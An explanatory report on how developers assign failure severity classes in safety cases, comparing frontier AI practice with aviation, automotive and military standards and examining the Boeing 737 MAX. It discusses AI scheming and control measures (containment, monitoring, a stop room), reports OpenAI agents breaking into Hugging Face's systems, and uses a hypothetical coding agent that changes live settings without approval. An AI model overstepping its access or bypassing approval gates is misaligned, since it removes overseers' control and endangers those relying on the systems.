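# Classifying failure severity in developer-authored safety cases for AI systems

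## What is a safety case, and what does a severity class do in it?

In a safety case, an organisation sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun writing them for their most capable models, called frontier models. The writer of a safety case has to decide how bad a given failure would be. Many industries record that decision as a severity class, a named band such as "minor" or "catastrophic", and much of the rest of the argument depends on it.

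*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after a run of accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. These adoptions reflected a change in how regulators worked. Instead of prescribing how to build something, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, works out how to meet it and argues that it has done so. That leaves a lot to the operator's judgement, usually including the first assessment of how bad a particular accident would be.

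Safety cases are widely used, but it is not settled whether they work. Habli and colleagues concede that organisations adopt them because the idea looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that they help. The official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how easily a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, while critics think they give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review.

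### The terms, in one example

Suppose a company lets a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, work on its payment service. The agent may propose changes to the live configuration (the settings the running service reads), but an engineer has to approve them. While finishing a task, the agent changes a setting without asking.

That change is a failure, meaning an event in which the system does something it should not or does not do something it should. It creates a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable. Here, the hazard is a payment service running on a setting that nobody has checked. Nothing may come of it if traffic is light and an engineer notices in the morning, but if traffic is heavy, the service could stop and leave thousands of customers unable to pay. Harm is the loss or injury that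 people suffer, in this case the failed payments and their consequences.

Severity is how bad the harm would be. Likelihood is the expected frequency or probability of either the failure or the harm, and the distinction matters because the two can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent does 100,000 tasks a year and makes an unauthorised change in one of every 10,000, which gives ten failures a year. If one in fifty of those changes stops the payment service, the harm occurs 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. Risk combines severity and likelihood, so in this example it is the harm from a payment outage about once every five years.

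If the same agent, with the same failure rates, worked on the software that dispatches ambulances, a stoppage could kill people. Severity therefore depends on the setting as well as the failure, so nobody can determine it from the model alone. Habli and colleagues make a version of this point in criticizing much of the recent work on frontier AI safety cases, which starts from a model's capabilities and leaves out where it will be used. They argue that a general-purpose model does not produce harm on its own. Weapons misuse, for instance, also requires a person with hostile intent and the resources to act on what the model supplies.

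The objection is fair but hard to act on, because developers release one model into thousands of settings at once. Buhl and colleagues accept that the setting for a frontier model will often be broad, with many users doing many different things. A developer can classify a failure by the worst setting in which it could credibly occur, or it can restrict the settings in which the model is used. If it does neither and classifies by the typical setting, a model used for ambulance dispatch gets only the protection suited to a payment page.

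### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the claims that must be true for the system to count as safe enough. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the case. For the agent on the payment service, a very small safety case might look like this.

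| Part | The coding agent on the payment service |
|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the agent, on this service, with an engineer on call day and night |
| Claim | Unauthorised changes to live settings stop payments less than once in ten years |
| Argument | The agent seldom attempts such a change; an approval gate blocks most attempts; engineers can undo the rest before payments stop |
| Evidence | Logs from trial tasks; tests of the gate; timed drills in undoing a change |
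| Defeater | The agent may behave differently in trials than in live work, so the logs may understate how often it attempts a change |

On the earlier figures, payments stop once in five years, so the developer has to show that the gate and the drills at least halve that rate for the claim to hold. The defeater alone does not invalidate the case. The developer might answer it by comparing the trial logs with monitored live work. If the developer has no answer, a reviewer should put less trust in the claim.

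In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. They also require the safety claim to be about outcomes, so it is not enough for a developer to show that the design meets a standard or that its staff used the best available tests.

Severity sits inside the claim. "Less than once in ten years" is a reasonable target if a stoppage means a bad evening for a shop, and nobody would accept it for ambulances. Buhl and colleagues make the same link with numbers in their sketch of a case for a frontier model, where they define unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The thousand deaths are the severity and the 10⁻⁷, once in ten million years, is the limit on likelihood that goes with it. (They offer the sketch as an illustration only and do not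 claim that a case built this way would be sound.)

In their sketch, the developer assesses the 10⁻⁷ indirectly. It asks experts to set "red lines", levels of ability below which the model supposedly could not cause an event of that size, and then tests whether the model stays below them. They call this an inability argument. The judgement about how bad things could get is made when the lines are set, so a reviewer cannot see it in the test scores. Buhl and colleagues therefore hold that a safety case must justify the thresholds in the developer's safety framework, the company-wide policy that sets them, as well as show that the developer kept to it.

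### What the class sets

The class first determines whether anyone analyses the failure at all. Analysts' time is limited, so every organisation leaves some failures out. Buhl and colleagues discuss only catastrophic risks, which they illustrate with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, because the companies' frameworks concentrate on harm of that order. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the company calls systemic risks, which include catastrophic risks under California's frontier AI law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. A failure in which an agent stops one company's payments would presumably fall outside both categories, so nothing in that process would require anyone to write an argument about it.

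When a developer analyses a failure, its severity class sets the maximum rate the developer may tolerate, and that rate is lower for more severe classes.

The severity class also affects how much evidence the safety case needs. Habli and colleagues say that the argument and evidence should be more detailed the more critical, novel and uncertain a system and its context are. The reason is practical as well as moral. A few years of good records can partly support a claim of "less than once in ten years", but no company has records that could support "less than once in ten million years", so the developer has to add other kinds of evidence and explain how together they support the claim.

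Finally, a severity class can determine who must sign off. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The LessWrong post *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes similar processes at other developers. Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and internal safety councils at Google DeepMind conduct a review once a model reaches an alert threshold. Where escalation depends on a severity grade, senior decision-makers see only the cases that more junior staff have graded highly enough.

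All of this weakens when the class drops one step. Suppose a long stoppage of the ambulance dispatch agent would kill fifty people. The company's scale, invented for this example, classes that as "catastrophic". A team under deadline writes "major" instead, reasoning that dispatchers could probably fall back on the telephone.

| What the class sets | Classed "catastrophic" | Classed "major" |
|---|---|---|
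| Analysis | Analysts trace every pathway to a stoppage, including ones never seen | Analysts trace the pathways that turned up in trials |
| Tolerated rate | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Evidence | Trials, gate tests, an independent attempt to defeat the gate, live monitoring | Trials and gate tests |
| Sign-off | Board committee, after outside review | Head of the product team |

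The change in the second row raises the accepted risk a hundredfold. If a stoppage kills *N* people and the company tolerates a rate of *r* stoppages per year, it accepts *N* × *r* expected deaths a year. For a stoppage that kills fifty people, that is 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005 at the catastrophic limit and 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 at the major limit. The increase equals the ratio of the two limits because changing the severity class doesn't change how many people the stoppage kills.

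Even that figure probably understates the problem. With thinner evidence, the true rate could exceed the looser limit without anyone knowing. The analysts have stopped looking for unseen pathways, one of which might have shown that the telephone fallback depends on the same software. The outside reviewer and the board committee, who might have questioned the word "major", never receive the file. Classifying a failure too low therefore removes the work that would have exposed the error, whereas classifying it too high costs money and causes delay, so somebody in the company is likely to complain.

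OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a real example of such a step, though its scale measures what a model can do, whereas a severity class measures how bad a particular failure would be. The framework uses capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which OpenAI has said that stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. If OpenAI classified a Critical model as High, the framework would not require safeguards during development, and the company could continue training and testing the model without them.

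### Who writes AI safety cases now

Developers write safety cases about their own systems. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. So far, AI companies have built the first stage more fully than the others, and they differ in what they produce. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still called the debate about frontier AI safety cases "nascent".

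In a safety case that outside reviewers have since examined, Google DeepMind argued that a model could not scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims its developer did not intend. The case uses the same kind of inability argument as Buhl and colleagues' sketch. If the model lacks the abilities that harmful scheming requires, the developer does not need to determine what the model is inclined to do. The argument then depends on whether the tests measure the right abilities, and it stops holding as models improve.

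Anthropic rates the risks from its own models in its Risk Reports. It has said that the reports will also describe how it checks a sample of its training data and rewards against its constitution, a document it wrote about how its model Claude should behave. This information about process is useful to outsiders, but by Buhl and colleagues' standard it becomes part of a safety case only once Anthropic uses it to support a claim about an outcome.

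OpenAI began using the term "safety case" in earnest after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

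The guidelines fall under three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Indian Express reported that they apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment. The technical safeguards include reviews of the training data, repeated attempts by the developer to break its own containment, tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and live monitoring that can pause a run.

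The guidelines are fairly demanding about sign-off. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. The managers in charge of the run answer for the case in their performance reviews. All of these managers work inside the company, however. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that managers at one level do not hold all the vetoes.

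Neither the opening and headings of OpenAI's post nor the press reports mention asking developers to class hazards by severity before a run begins. The nearest thing is a "severity table for escalations", which thezvi mentions alongside a guideline that more severe incidents should go further up the company. The table seems to rate events that have already happened. Staff could use it to decide whom to alert after the coding agent has changed the setting, but not to decide beforehand how rare such changes must be. The guidelines might ask for advance classes somewhere in their detail, but the available evidence is too thin to show whether they do. Thezvi's complaint about the table is that an attempt should count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

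OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the three stages a model goes through at the company: research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on alignment and on controls around the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports another control from the same announcement, a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. A developer could cite such a control to justify putting a failure in a lower severity class, and a reviewer would then want to know whether the harm takes longer than 35 seconds to occur.

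OpenAI says it asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This judgement covers the model and its surroundings as a whole, and can be sensible without severity classes for particular failures. However, the lack of classes makes the threshold for escalation harder for an outsider to see. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's safety committee, but this wording doesn't specify which determinations must be reviewed.

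## How do established industries assign severity classes?

Engineers who build airliners, cars and weapons use written definitions to grade the severity of failures, starting at the design stage. The industries share a vocabulary, but the same word can mean different things in different industries. For example, one death is enough for a failure to be "catastrophic" under the US military standard, while the guidance for airliners requires at least two.

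### Civil aviation

Rule 25.1309 governs the systems and equipment of large airliners in both the US and Europe. Manufacturers can show compliance by following the guidance in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) or its close counterpart in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

Aviation engineers classify "failure conditions", which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the weather. For example, losing the brakes matters far more on landing than at the gate. Engineers identify these conditions by considering what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned. They also have to consider functions together because, as the FAA warns, failures that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic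 in combination.

| Class | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | DO-178C software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ (for reference only) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew; physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
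| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; a crew too stretched to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probabilities are averages over every aircraft of the type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. Over that time, a catastrophic failure condition at its limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.09 times on average, so probably never. A hazardous one could occur nine times and a major one 900 times.

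The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation. The British regulator worked towards it in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. Severe accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulator reasoned that a new design should therefore have no more than one such accident from its systems in ten million hours. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system at once, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. EASA describes the figure of a hundred as arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet every individual limit and still have three times the target rate of accidents. The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it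 says the figures are not accident-rate goals.

A low calculated probability is not sufficient on its own. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable the failure. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ also counts for little if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The classes have also changed over time. The US rule had no hazardous class until August 2024. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) classified a failure that left the crew too overloaded to do its job as "major", along with much milder failures, although the agency wanted the more severe ones to be rarer. European regulators already had a separate class for those. A reviewer comparing assessments from different years or continents may therefore find the same failure in two different classes.

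### Cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers consider a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things: the severity of the harm it could cause, exposure (how often cars are in that situation), and controllability (how likely the driver or others nearby are to prevent the harm).

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
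|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | So unusual that engineers may disregard it | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% can avoid it |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can avoid it |
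| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% of driving time | (not used) |

Engineers use the percentages to guide their judgement. Together the ratings give a criticality, called an automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Each cell in the next table lists the levels for C1, C2 and C3, in that order. "QM" (quality management) means that the carmaker's ordinary quality process is enough. A malfunction rated zero on any scale also gets no safety level.

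| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| E3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4 | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

In an invented example, the motor of an electric power-steering system turns the wheels sharply without driver input on a two-way country road at 90 km/h. The car could cross into oncoming traffic within about a second, and a head-on crash at that speed could well kill, so severity is S3. Many drivers spend more than a tenth of their time on roads like this, so exposure is E4. The motor is stronger than most people's arms and there is hardly any time to react, so fewer than 90% of drivers could hold the lane, which makes controllability C3. The row for E4 and the column for S3 give level D.

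Now suppose the engineers fit a weaker motor, and trials show that 95% of ordinary drivers can hold the car against it. Controllability improves to C2 and the level drops to C, even though the crash is just as deadly for the drivers who can't hold the car.

A shortcut for reading the table is to add the three numbers. A total of ten gives D, nine C, eight B, seven A, and anything less QM. Adding works fairly well because neighbouring bands of exposure and controllability differ by roughly a factor of ten, so one step down on either scale makes the harm about ten times less likely.

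Unlike in aviation, where the severity class alone fixes the tolerated probability, a car malfunction that could kill may be assigned anything from level D to no safety level (S3 with E1 and C1). A reviewer who sees only the final letter can't tell whether the engineers thought the harm mild, rare or easy to avoid.

Exposure is the easiest rating to understate. An engineer could divide "country road" into narrower situations, such as a country road at night in heavy rain, until each takes up less than 1% of driving time. The steering fault would then be rated E2 and assigned level B. ISO 26262 forbids dividing situations so finely that the level falls inappropriately. It also forbids lowering the exposure rating on the grounds that only a few cars have the system.

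### The US military

Programmes that buy or build American military equipment use the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, issued in 2012. Its severity categories include criteria for injury, environmental damage and financial loss, perhaps because the standard covers everything from aircraft to chemical stores. Meeting any one of a category's criteria is enough to assign that category.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Loss |
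|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

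Dollar limits make the severity classes easy to apply, but the same loss can change class when the limits are revised. The 2000 edition suggested $1 million as the start of the top class. The department raised the limits in the 2012 edition, which moved a $5 million loss with no injuries from catastrophic to critical.

An assessor pairs the category with one of six levels of likelihood, from "frequent" to "eliminated", and reads the risk from a matrix. A catastrophic hazard ranks as a serious risk if it is "remote" and a medium risk even if it is "improbable". Designers can remove it from the matrix only by eliminating the hazard. According to a briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, programmes must use the standard definitions and matrix unless they obtain formal approval for their own. A developer that writes the scale for its own product has no such check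 unless someone outside the company must approve the scale.

### Why software gets a level of rigour

A manufacturer can calculate a hydraulic pump's failure rate by running a thousand pumps until they break and counting the hours. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy has the same faults from the first day, and each fault causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur.

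A second computer running the same program gives no protection against a mistake in that program, because both computers can fail on the same input. Two pumps, by contrast, seldom break in the same minute. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It therefore counts a mistake shared by both computers as one failure, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

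Some reliability engineers assign failure rates to software, reasoning that nobody can predict when the input that triggers a failure will arrive. Aviation regulators take a different approach. In 1988 the FAA said it was not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors left in software after development and testing. In its 2024 guidance, it added that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and that the severity of the possible effects should determine how rigorous development is. The severity class sets a level of rigour, meaning the development and checking tasks that the developer must complete.

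When EASA answered comments on a proposed change to its guidance, it wrote that for development mistakes, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as assurance level A. Airbus had objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective. EASA accepted the comment only in part and held that the developer must still reach that level of confidence.

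DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, lists the tasks required at each level. It has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Higher levels require more thorough testing. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

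Moving from level B to level A cuts the tolerated probability of the failure condition a hundredfold but adds only two objectives, although people other than the author must check more of the objectives. No formula converts between probabilities and objectives. Level A is evidence of how carefully people specified, wrote and tested the program, not a measured rate of one failure in a billion hours. It is a separate question whether the same kind of care suits an AI model, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line.

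ISO 26262 also treats random hardware failures and software differently. At level D, its strictest, carmakers aim for fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour, while for software they follow graded lists of design and test methods.

Under MIL-STD-882E, assessors also choose a software control category, which reflects how much the software can do without human intervention. They then combine it with the severity category to get a software criticality index from 1 (the strictest) to 5.

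| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility for a person or another system to detect a fault and intervene before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent an accident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
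| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions; several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses but need not act on to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls no such hardware and supplies no safety-significant or time-sensitive information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

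The index determines how much safety work the programme must do. At index 1, the programme analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and runs in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 drops the analysis of the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing specific to safety. If a programme doesn't complete the required work, it has to record the software's contribution as a risk, whereas many schemes would just leave a gap in the file. The recorded risk is high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4.

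The department wrote these categories for software that commands equipment, but they also fit the coding agent described earlier fairly well. Suppose the agent works on an ambulance dispatch system, where a stoppage could kill people. If it can change live settings and nobody can intervene in time, it belongs in category 1, with index 1. If an independent monitor has time to reverse the change, the agent moves to category 2, but the index stays at 1 because the harm is catastrophic. If an engineer must complete every change, and further independent mechanisms back up the engineer, the agent is in category 3 and the index is 2.

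An approval gate supports category 3 only if the agent cannot bypass it. A developer would probably cite its gate to claim category 3, but the failure in the example was that the agent changed a setting without asking.

### Worst case or likely outcome?

A failure can have several possible outcomes, and the assessor has to decide which one to base the severity class on. Aviation tends to use the worst. Engineers must consider circumstances that would make the effect more severe, such as bad weather or a long diversion, although they may ignore combinations they don't expect to occur. Any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is classed as catastrophic unless specific guidance allows otherwise, so a manufacturer can't ordinarily argue for a lower class on the grounds that some crews would survive a forced landing.

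The FAA also lets a manufacturer dismiss a failure as not credible only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude that it would not happen. The manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to reach that conclusion. In 1988 the FAA added that a service record without the failure, however extensive, "can never be enough" to justify dismissing it. Together these rules come close to a definition of the credible worst case, which is the most severe outcome that a manufacturer may not dismiss.

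ISO 26262 bases severity ratings more closely on the likely outcome. Its guidance reserves S3, the highest class, for situations with more than a 10% chance of the most severe injuries, so a type of crash that kills one person in fifty could get a lower rating. The standard's instruction to choose the higher rating when there is reasonable doubt partly offsets this.

The US military's system safety standard has changed how it defines severity. The 1993 edition based severity on the "worst credible mishap" and the 2000 edition on the "most reasonable credible mishap". Since 2012, the standard has required assessors to identify the potential for death, injury, damage or loss. This seems closer to the 1993 wording but leaves "credible" undefined.

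Either approach can work if the likelihood refers to the same outcome as the severity class. Suppose ambulance dispatch stops ten times a year and one stoppage in ten kills somebody. An assessor could record a catastrophic outcome once a year and a harmless delay nine times a year. An entry of "minor, ten times a year" would describe the usual stoppage accurately but omit the deaths.

### Before or after safeguards?

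Most safeguards make harm less likely but not less severe. Losing all braking is as dangerous on an aircraft with three brake systems as on an aircraft with one, but it happens less often. An assessor who uses the spare systems to justify both a lower severity class and a lower likelihood counts the same protection twice.

ISO 26262 has the strictest rule. Engineers must rate the system as if it had none of its own safety mechanisms, including any already used in earlier models. In the steering example, the weaker motor lowers the rating because it limits what the system can physically do, but a software limiter on a strong motor would leave the malfunction at level D. Engineers may still consider the driver's ability to respond and any sufficiently independent protection outside the system.

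Aviation is more permissive, because a failure can be given a lower severity class if an unaffected system does the same job or if the crew can act. Before a manufacturer counts on the crew, the FAA expects it to verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably act in time. The action must not demand exceptional skill or strength, and it has to be in the flight manual. Engineers must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

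The weak point is crew error, which the FAA does not consider feasible to quantify. Once an action passes these checks, the analysis assumes that every crew performs it. A similar assumption about pilots' reactions was central to the Boeing 737 MAX case.

Aviation engineers also classify the loss of safeguards. Losing a failure warning counts as major unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Some safeguards fail without anyone noticing, which leaves the aircraft one failure away from disaster. If the manufacturer can't design that situation out, the probability that the safeguard has already failed must be no more than one in 1,000. In the simplest case, the remaining failure must be no more frequent than about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the remaining failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that the safeguard has already failed must be no more than one in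 10,000.

Under MIL-STD-882E, programmes assess risk before and after safeguards and keep both results, with the initial assessment as a fixed baseline. The later assessment gives the risk the programme expects once its planned measures are in place. The standard ranks design changes above warnings and training. For the ambulance agent, an approval gate and a monitor might move the entry from "catastrophic, probable" to "catastrophic, remote". If the later entry said "marginal", a reviewer could ask which design change had made a stoppage less deadly.

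## What has happened when a developer set the class too low?

Boeing classed a failure in the flight controls of its 737 MAX airliner as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That failure contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The team responsible for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft accepted a fire risk as "tolerable", and a fire of that kind killed 14 people in 2006. In both cases, investigators later used the safety paperwork to work out where the ratings had gone wrong.

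### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) they tended to push its nose further up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. They could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

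The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, also gives a commercial reason for MCAS. The function made the MAX handle so much like the previous model that pilots would need no simulator training to switch. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew raised it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. Another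 157 died on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar false reading.

Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS while designing the aircraft. KNKT reports that Boeing classed the failure as "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in routine flying, and as "hazardous" in the operational envelope, which includes less usual conditions. Neither class covers the loss of the aircraft.

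The "major" class depended on Boeing's assumption that the pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, hold the nose up with the control column, and immediately use the trim switches to take the load off the column. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. KNKT says Boeing allowed three seconds for the first response. If every crew did all this, an unintended activation would only add to their work.

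Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. A reviewer who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidance would probably have accepted the rating.

### What "major" permitted

A major failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, which is a fairly loose limit. The class also meant that Boeing did not have to do two analyses that aviation engineers generally reserve for the higher classes. One is a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The other is a failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from each part and traces what happens if it fails. KNKT believes this second analysis would have revealed how much depended on one sensor. Boeing could have given MCAS a second sensor as a check,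 but the class did not require one.

KNKT also criticises Boeing for letting a failure rated "hazardous" depend on a single sensor. A hazardous failure may occur no more than about once in ten million hours, and meeting that limit generally takes two sensors.

The sensor was not especially unreliable. KNKT estimates that the MAX fleet had flown 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. With two sensors on each aircraft, one failure in that time gives a rate of one in a million hours, which is a tenth of the limit for a major failure and ten times the limit for a hazardous one. An estimate from a single failure is very rough, and the record of the whole 737 fleet looks better. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing counted 25 activations of the stall warning, mostly because of faulty sensors, or about one in ten million hours. Both rates were acceptable for a major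 failure, the class Boeing had chosen, so the mistake was in choosing that class.

The tests made the pilots' task too easy. In a flight simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots coped, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the same fault also set the captain's control column shaking and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the Lion Air crew had several problems to recognise at once instead of one. Boeing's engineering and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement as it came.

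Boeing rated false sensor readings as more severe in a separate analysis of the air data system, which supplies airspeed and altitude. It classed the worst case as potentially catastrophic until the crew recognised the problem. Boeing accepted that risk because it would take two independent failures, which it considered too improbable to matter, but only one of those failures was needed for MCAS to push the nose down.

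### A stronger MCAS with the same class

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that it needed more movement at low speed, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could travel a total of 4.2 degrees nose-down. Using up that travel would have taken seven uncorrected activations at the old limit, but took two at the new one.

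Investigators differ on how carefully Boeing reconsidered the class. The NTSB says that after the change, which Boeing decided on in March 2016, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator and the class stayed the same. KNKT says Boeing never simulated an unintended movement of the full 2.5 degrees. Without that test, pilots probably could not have re-evaluated the stronger function properly.

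Boeing also left the stabiliser's safety assessment document out of date. It briefed the FAA's flight test staff on the stronger MCAS, but KNKT thinks the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. From March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it worked in the background and crews were not expected to encounter it, and the FAA agreed. The rating therefore relied on a prompt response from pilots who had not been told that MCAS existed.

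Three crews met the fault, and the only one to land safely was flying the Lion Air aircraft that crashed the next day. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that crew that the aircraft was diving, and they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to find the solution. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, much as Boeing had assumed, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been pushing the nose down for ten seconds. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser while the aircraft was still out of trim, and apparently restored the power shortly before the crash. Three crews are too few to calculate a recovery rate, but a "major" class is right only if practically every crew recovers.

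The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before relying on the crew. When it announced the report, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions.

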